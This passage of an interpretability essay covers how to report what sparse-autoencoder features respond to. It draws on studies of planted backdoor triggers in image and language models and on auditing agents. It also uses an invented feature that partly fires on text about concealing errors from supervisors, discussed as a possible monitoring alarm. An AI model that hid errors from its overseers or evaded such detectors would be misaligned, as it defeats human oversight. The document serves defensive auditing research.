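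Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry beat the earlier record of 49 percent, and that two of the five entries identified all four secret triggers in a further set. By then, at least one method had helped people find each patch and object trigger, but style triggers were still hard to find.

The entries show why max-selection misses such patterns. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the output neuron's activation tended to produce the ordinary appearance of the class, which hid the triggers. Changing the objective and adding a reward for variety reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Two other teams penalised images that looked like the target class, which pushes the search away from the known facet. Nicolson compared the altered network with a clean one and looked for concepts that affected only the altered one.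 A researcher studying the invented feature could likewise penalise similarity to recipes and legal text. Nicolson's method requires a version of the model without the suspected pattern.

These results may overstate how easily people would find a natural facet. Planting tends to create a strong link between trigger and response, as the 2023 study acknowledges, and participants only had to recognise the trigger in a list.

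*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models with planted triggers, which are words that make an English text continue in another language. Suppressing selected SAE features suppressed the switch, and activating features associated with the trigger could cause it in ordinary prompts, mainly for French. The researchers knew about the triggers in advance, so the study is better evidence that SAE features can represent a rare trigger than that an auditor would find one.

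### Weighting facets by harm

A simple way to decide which facets deserve attention is to multiply each facet's share by its severity, meaning the harm that would result from overlooking one firing of that kind. If facet j has share pⱼ and severity sⱼ, its weight is

wⱼ = pⱼ × sⱼ.

Suppose recipes and legal text both have a severity of 1. The error-hiding facet outranks legal text once its severity exceeds 9, because 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, and outranks recipes once its severity exceeds 90. Applying the same weights to recall penalizes a label more for omitting a harmful facet.

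| Severity of error-hiding | Its weight (recipes 0.90, legal text 0.09) | Its rank | Weighted recall of "recipes and legal text" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | Third | 99% |
| 10 | 0.10 | Second | 91% |
| 50 | 0.50 | Second | 66% |
| 100 | 1.00 | First | 50% |

The shares should be measured on text similar to what the model will handle in use. If recipes and contracts were only a hundredth as common in a coding assistant's text as in the original corpus, but error-hiding passages were just as common, the facet's share would rise from 1 to 50 percent. Multiplication is also appropriate only if harm grows in proportion to the number of overlooked firings. If one concealed error could cause a disaster, the share matters much less, and worst-facet recall is the better measure.

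Someone has to choose the severities, because they can't be derived from the network. Anthropic's list of concepts to monitor, which included deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, in effect has two severity levels, listed and unlisted. The company added features that its staff noticed in individual transcripts, which reduces the risk of missing something nobody thought to list. A developer knows its model well but has an interest in a favourable result. An outside auditor is more independent, and the organisation using the model may know best how much harm a mistake would do.

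These people don't need to agree on an exact number. If one thinks hiding an error is 20 times as severe as the other facets and another thinks it is 80 times, both will rank it second. They should write down their severity ratings before seeing any examples, so that a vivid passage doesn't change them.

### The risk of finding what one is looking for

A search for alarming facets will also produce false ones. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 features, of which ten have such a facet, with a test that detects all ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The test will flag about 60 features, and only one in six of those will have an alarming facet. Repeating the test on fresh passages would reduce the false results from about 50 to two or three, if the errors in the two tests are independent. Readers alone can't be relied on to catch false results, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' control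 with random directions showed.

Severity weights can make this worse. A suspected facet with a share of 1 percent and a severity of 1,000 has a weight of 10. Even if it has only a 5 percent chance of being real, its expected weight is 0.5, more than five times that of legal text. That is a good reason to test it next, but not to list it as a facet in a report.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that false leads made audits less successful. One of their tools steered the model towards honesty, but this often produced false admissions of misalignment. The auditing agent investigated those admissions, and its success rate was 22.3 percent, compared with 35.5 percent without the tool.

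### Whether a rare facet affects the output

A facet's rarity alone is weak evidence that it has no effect on what the model does. In the 2023 study, each patch and style trigger appeared in 1 in 3,000 training images, but in tests these triggers produced the wrong answer 82 to 100 percent of the time. Those triggers were deliberate, however, and a natural facet of the same rarity could well do nothing.

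A causal test can help settle the question. The researcher takes passages that are about hiding an error and that activate the feature, sets the feature to zero, and checks whether the model becomes more or less likely to continue the passages with concealment. As a control, the researcher changes the model's state by the same amount in random directions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that causing a behaviour and suppressing it need separate tests, because the two effects may not match. The passages should therefore include some where the model would normally conceal the error and some where it would report it.

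A clear effect shows that the facet matters, but the lack of one is harder to interpret. Suppressing any one of the three Qwen features did no visible damage, but suppressing all three together did a lot, probably because the remaining features compensate when only one is suppressed. A feature with no effect on the output can also work as an alarm, since it only has to fire when concealment occurs. The objection is therefore stronger for steering than for monitoring.

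Better dictionaries may leave fewer hidden facets to report by giving more patterns their own units, but rare patterns will probably be among the last to get them. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction across all text, and a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 tokens contributes little to the total error.

Larger dictionaries have not clearly solved the problem. When *Neurons Speak in Ranges* compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 units, masking whole features lowered accuracy on other topics by 16.9 points in the smaller SAE and 17.5 in the larger one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite Leask and colleagues, who found that the set of basic features depends on dictionary size. If so, a larger dictionary may divide the same patterns differently instead of arriving at a final list.

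## Writing the report: a worked example

As long as some patterns share a unit, a feature report needs to describe several patterns and the limits of the search that found them. Suppose a researcher reads 630 random firings of the invented feature, each from a different document, and lists the patterns. She then sorts 1,000 new firings into those patterns. Finally, she searches the remaining firings by content until she has 100 for each pattern, and uses these to measure activations and effects on the model's output.

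The report could look like this. All of it is invented, including the examples and the effects.

| | Recipes | Legal boilerplate | Hiding an error from a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firings (95% interval) | 90% (88–92%) | 9% (7–11%) | 1% (0.5–1.8%) |
| Activation, middle 95% | 2–6 | 6–10 | 3–7 |
| Typical example (activation) | "Simmer for 20 minutes, stirring often" (4.1) | "The tenant shall not sublet the premises" (8.2) | "She deleted the failed run before her manager saw it" (5.1) |
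| Typical example | "Fold the egg whites into the batter" (3.9) | "This warranty is void if the seal is broken" (7.8) | "He signed for the missed dose so the head nurse wouldn't notice" (4.9) |
| Borderline example | "Mix flour, salt and water to make modelling dough" (2.1) | "Guests must leave their rooms by 11 a.m." (6.1) | "He waited until after his review to mention the mistake" (3.1) |
| Invented effect of setting the feature to zero, in 100 passages | Plausible next step: 95 before, 95 after | Standard clause: 88 before, 61 after | Concealment: 24 before, 43 after |
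| Same measure after a random change of equal size (invented) | 95 | 87 | 25 |
| How found | Data: random firings | Data: random firings | Data: 6 of 630 random firings |

The remaining lines apply to the whole feature.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Corpus | 10 million tokens of English text, with 100,000 firings |
| Threshold | Any activation above zero |
| Samples | 630 random firings to list the patterns, 1,000 fresh ones to check the list |
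| Firings left unexplained | 0 of 1,000 |
| Largest share an unseen pattern could have | 0.3%, with 95% confidence |

### What the less familiar lines add

The borderline examples show where a pattern ends. One involves modelling dough, which isn't food, so the feature may respond to mixing instructions in general, and a reader can test that. In another, an employee delays a confession, so the third pattern may include more than outright concealment.

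The 0.3 percent bound comes from the rule of three, which applies only because all 1,000 fresh firings fitted a listed pattern. If four had not, the upper bound on the share of firings that fit no listed pattern would rise to about 0.9 percent, and the report should print those four firings.

A pattern found only by generation would have the entry "generated; share unknown". A feature's failure to fire on generated text also needs careful interpretation. Tian and colleagues show eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 but which fired on none of the texts written to resemble their examples. Three of them may have failed because the new texts began with the activating words, so a researcher should try adding ordinary text before those words.

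The effect on output needs a separate test in each context, because examples alone don't predict it well. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that fire on the word "green" and directly promote green-related words in the output. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the second didn't change the answer. When they asked for the hex value of green, the code that web pages use for the colour, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. A test on the grass question alone would have suggested that the second feature had no effect.

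Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature would change the model's answer to a given prompt. A language model ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
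|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and promoted output words | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and the later features it influences most | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

The test was small, with ten groups, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. Still, using the strongest examples was barely better than guessing, so they are a poor substitute for changing the feature and observing the result.

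*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured form, so an auditor can recompute the results. For a feature report, that should include the list of sampled firings and the pattern assigned to each. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should also disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. One assumption in the invented report is that setting the feature to zero leaves the model in a state it could reach in normal use. The random changes only partly check this.

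### Three reports on the same feature

The next table compares the full report with the reports that averaging and max-selection would give. In each of the first two reports in the table, the sentence that a reader should not believe is in bold.

| Averaging | Max-selection | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Label: cooking recipes | Label: legal boilerplate | Label: at least three patterns found: recipes (90%), legal boilerplate (9%), hiding an error from a supervisor (1%) |
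| The mean activation is 4.4. | The highest activation is 11.8. | Activations are mostly 2–6 on recipes, 6–10 on legal text and 3–7 on error-hiding. |
| Firings near the centre are on recipes. | The 20 strongest firings are on legal text. | No further pattern appeared in 1,000 random firings. |
| **The feature responds to a single concept, cooking.** (Unsupported, and false) | **Weaker firings are fainter cases of legal text.** (Unsupported, and false) | Setting the feature to zero made concealment more likely in passages about hiding an error. (Invented effect) |

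The other sentences in the first two columns are true, which makes these reports easy to trust. But averaging can't show how many patterns there are, and the claim about weaker firings extrapolates from the top 20 to firings that nobody had read. Only about 1 in 430 firings with an activation below 6 is on legal text.

### Rules of wording

| Write | Instead of | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "At least three patterns found" | "Three patterns" | Data can establish that a pattern exists but can't rule out rarer ones. |
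| "No further pattern in 1,000 random firings" | "No other pattern" | A sample of 1,000 can easily miss a pattern with a share below 0.3 percent. |
| "Fires on passages about hiding an error" | "Fires when the model hides an error" | The examples are texts that the model read, not things it did. |
| "Different patterns", until someone has tested for a shared concept | "Unrelated patterns" | Two patterns that look unrelated may share a concept that the reader hasn't thought of. |

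To justify calling legal text and error-hiding "unrelated", the researcher could look for a shared concept, such as "responsibility for mistakes", since many contracts deal with liability. The researcher would then test the feature on 30 accident reports and public apologies. If it fires on none of them, its firing rate on such texts is below about 10 percent, and that explanation fails. Another shared concept could still exist, so the report should name the ones the researcher tried.

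*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* points out that labeling a feature with a subject also implies that it fires however someone writes about that subject. Readers therefore need to know that the corpus was in English, especially if they plan to use the feature on other languages.

### When there is room for one line, or no good label

One line is often enough to report several patterns. A language model that writes labels for Neuronpedia has a 20-word limit, and the label "At least three patterns: recipes 90%, legal boilerplate 9%, hiding an error from a supervisor 1%" is 16 words long.

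If there is room to name only one pattern, "recipes, and at least two other patterns" is still accurate. An index for safety auditors should name the pattern with the greatest weight after allowing for severity, so "hiding an error (1% of firings), and at least two other patterns" would be better. That label also contains the words an auditor would search for.

A researcher should not name a pattern if readers find one in the feature's firings no more often than in random text, or if the pattern disappears in a fresh sample. *DECODE* attributes such noisy features to the SAE rather than to the model writing the explanation. The entry could be "no coherent pattern found in 300 random firings", followed by a few of those firings.

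Neuronpedia has an example of what can happen when a labelling program has no such option. One unit's ten strongest tokens were "Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked" four times, "time" twice and "DIAG". Where the label should be, the page has the language model's unfinished notes about what these tokens might have in common.

A researcher can still label a feature that responds to several clear but unrelated patterns. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system reports all the competing explanations of such a feature, with the evidence for each. If a researcher can explain only some of the firings, the label can be partial, such as "recipes (40%); the rest unexplained". The report on a very rare feature should also include a caution. If a feature has fired 12 times, always on recipes, another pattern could still account for up to 22 percent of its firings.

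### What current dashboards display

Public dashboards grew out of the feature browser that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023, which showed each feature's direct effects on the output and examples that activate it. *SAEDashboard*, an open-source tool modelled on Anthropic's, displays activations, promoted output tokens and correlations between features. Such dashboards may also include a histogram of activations and examples from several ranges of activation strength.

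Neuronpedia's site guide, *SAE Features*, describes similar pages that have short explanations, some of them scored. Visitors can also enter their own text to see whether the feature fires. One feature, from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B, is labeled "plotly dash code", after two Python charting tools. The comparison below uses Neuronpedia's entries for that feature where they exist.

| Line in the full report | Neuronpedia |
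|---|---|
| Corpus and its size | Yes: 238,145 passages of 512 tokens from two collections of chatbot conversations |
| How often the feature fires | Yes: on 0.008% of tokens |
| Name of each pattern | Usually one label for the whole feature |
| Share and activation range of each pattern | No |
| Typical and borderline examples of each pattern | Strongest examples, not sorted by pattern |
| Effect on output in each context | Directly promoted tokens, and a tool for trying changes |
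| How someone found each pattern | The labelling method and model, but not the evidence for each pattern |
| Firings left unexplained | No |
| Largest share an unseen pattern could have | No |

Filling in the missing lines wouldn't require much new data. The "plotly" unit fired roughly 10,000 times in that corpus, so a researcher could draw 1,000 random firings from the existing run.

The report needs these lines even if it also gives the label's score. One score that Neuronpedia displays is the average of how often a judge correctly identifies activating passages, sampled from the whole activation range, and how often it correctly identifies non-activating ones. With the label "recipes", an ideal judge would be right about 90 percent of the activating passages and 100 percent of the others. The average would be 95 percent, which would give a reader little reason to look for a missing pattern.

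A feature with several labels doesn't necessarily respond to several patterns. One Neuronpedia page has three labels, generated with different methods and models, and all three are about the word "explain" and its variants.

At least one existing dashboard labels parts of a unit separately. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes this dashboard, which was made for a model trained on Python code in which both positive and negative activations have meaning. It shows the strongest activations of each sign side by side, with separate labels. One neuron's strongest positive activations are on the keyword "for", and its strongest negative ones are on the function "sorted". The same layout could show separate patterns within the positive activations, but someone would have to sort the examples first.

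Dashboards also list similar features, which the full report does not. Zhang and Wang show why such a list is useful. In an SAE for the language model Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Yet adding either feature's direction to the model's state usually made the same word, "aim", more likely. Someone who wants to remove an effect therefore needs to know which other features can produce it.

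### Cost, and which features to examine fully

For the invented report, a language model has to read about 2,600 short texts: the 1,630 random firings, 90 passages for testing shared concepts (30 for each pair of patterns), and 900 continuations. The continuations come from 100 passages for each of three patterns, with each passage continued three times: with the feature unchanged, with it set to zero, and with it left alone while a random change of equal size is made elsewhere. At 200 tokens per text, including instructions, the total is about 520,000 tokens. At $1 per million tokens, this costs about 50 cents per feature, plus the cost of running the model under study.

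Human time costs more than the language-model fees, since checking 100 of the model's decisions and writing the report might take an hour. The SAE behind the "plotly" page has about 262,000 units, so full reports on all of them would take around $130,000 in fees and 130 years of full-time work. Neuronpedia's search covers 50 million features and other directions.

Full reports should therefore be written first for features that someone plans to use as alarms, steer with or cite in an audit. Zhang and Wang also recommend checking an SAE's dominant features, those with the largest shares of its total activation.

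Two quick screens can help with the rest. One is to write a label from the 20 strongest firings and another from 20 random ones, then check whether the labels disagree. The invented feature would get "legal boilerplate" and "cooking recipes", which is enough to justify a closer look. *DECODE* uses a related signal, scoring from 0 to 1 how far explanations from three language models agree. Agreement is less reassuring if all three models were given the same examples, since their explanations could all miss the same pattern.

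Hiding an error would not appear in either label, so a second screen should look for rare patterns that matter, using contrasting texts as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. With, say, 100 passages about hiding errors and 100 about reporting them, one run can test every feature in the SAE. A feature that fires on only a fifth of the error-hiding passages would still fire on about 20 of them. Features that neither screen flags can keep a short label, with a note that nobody has examined them for further patterns.
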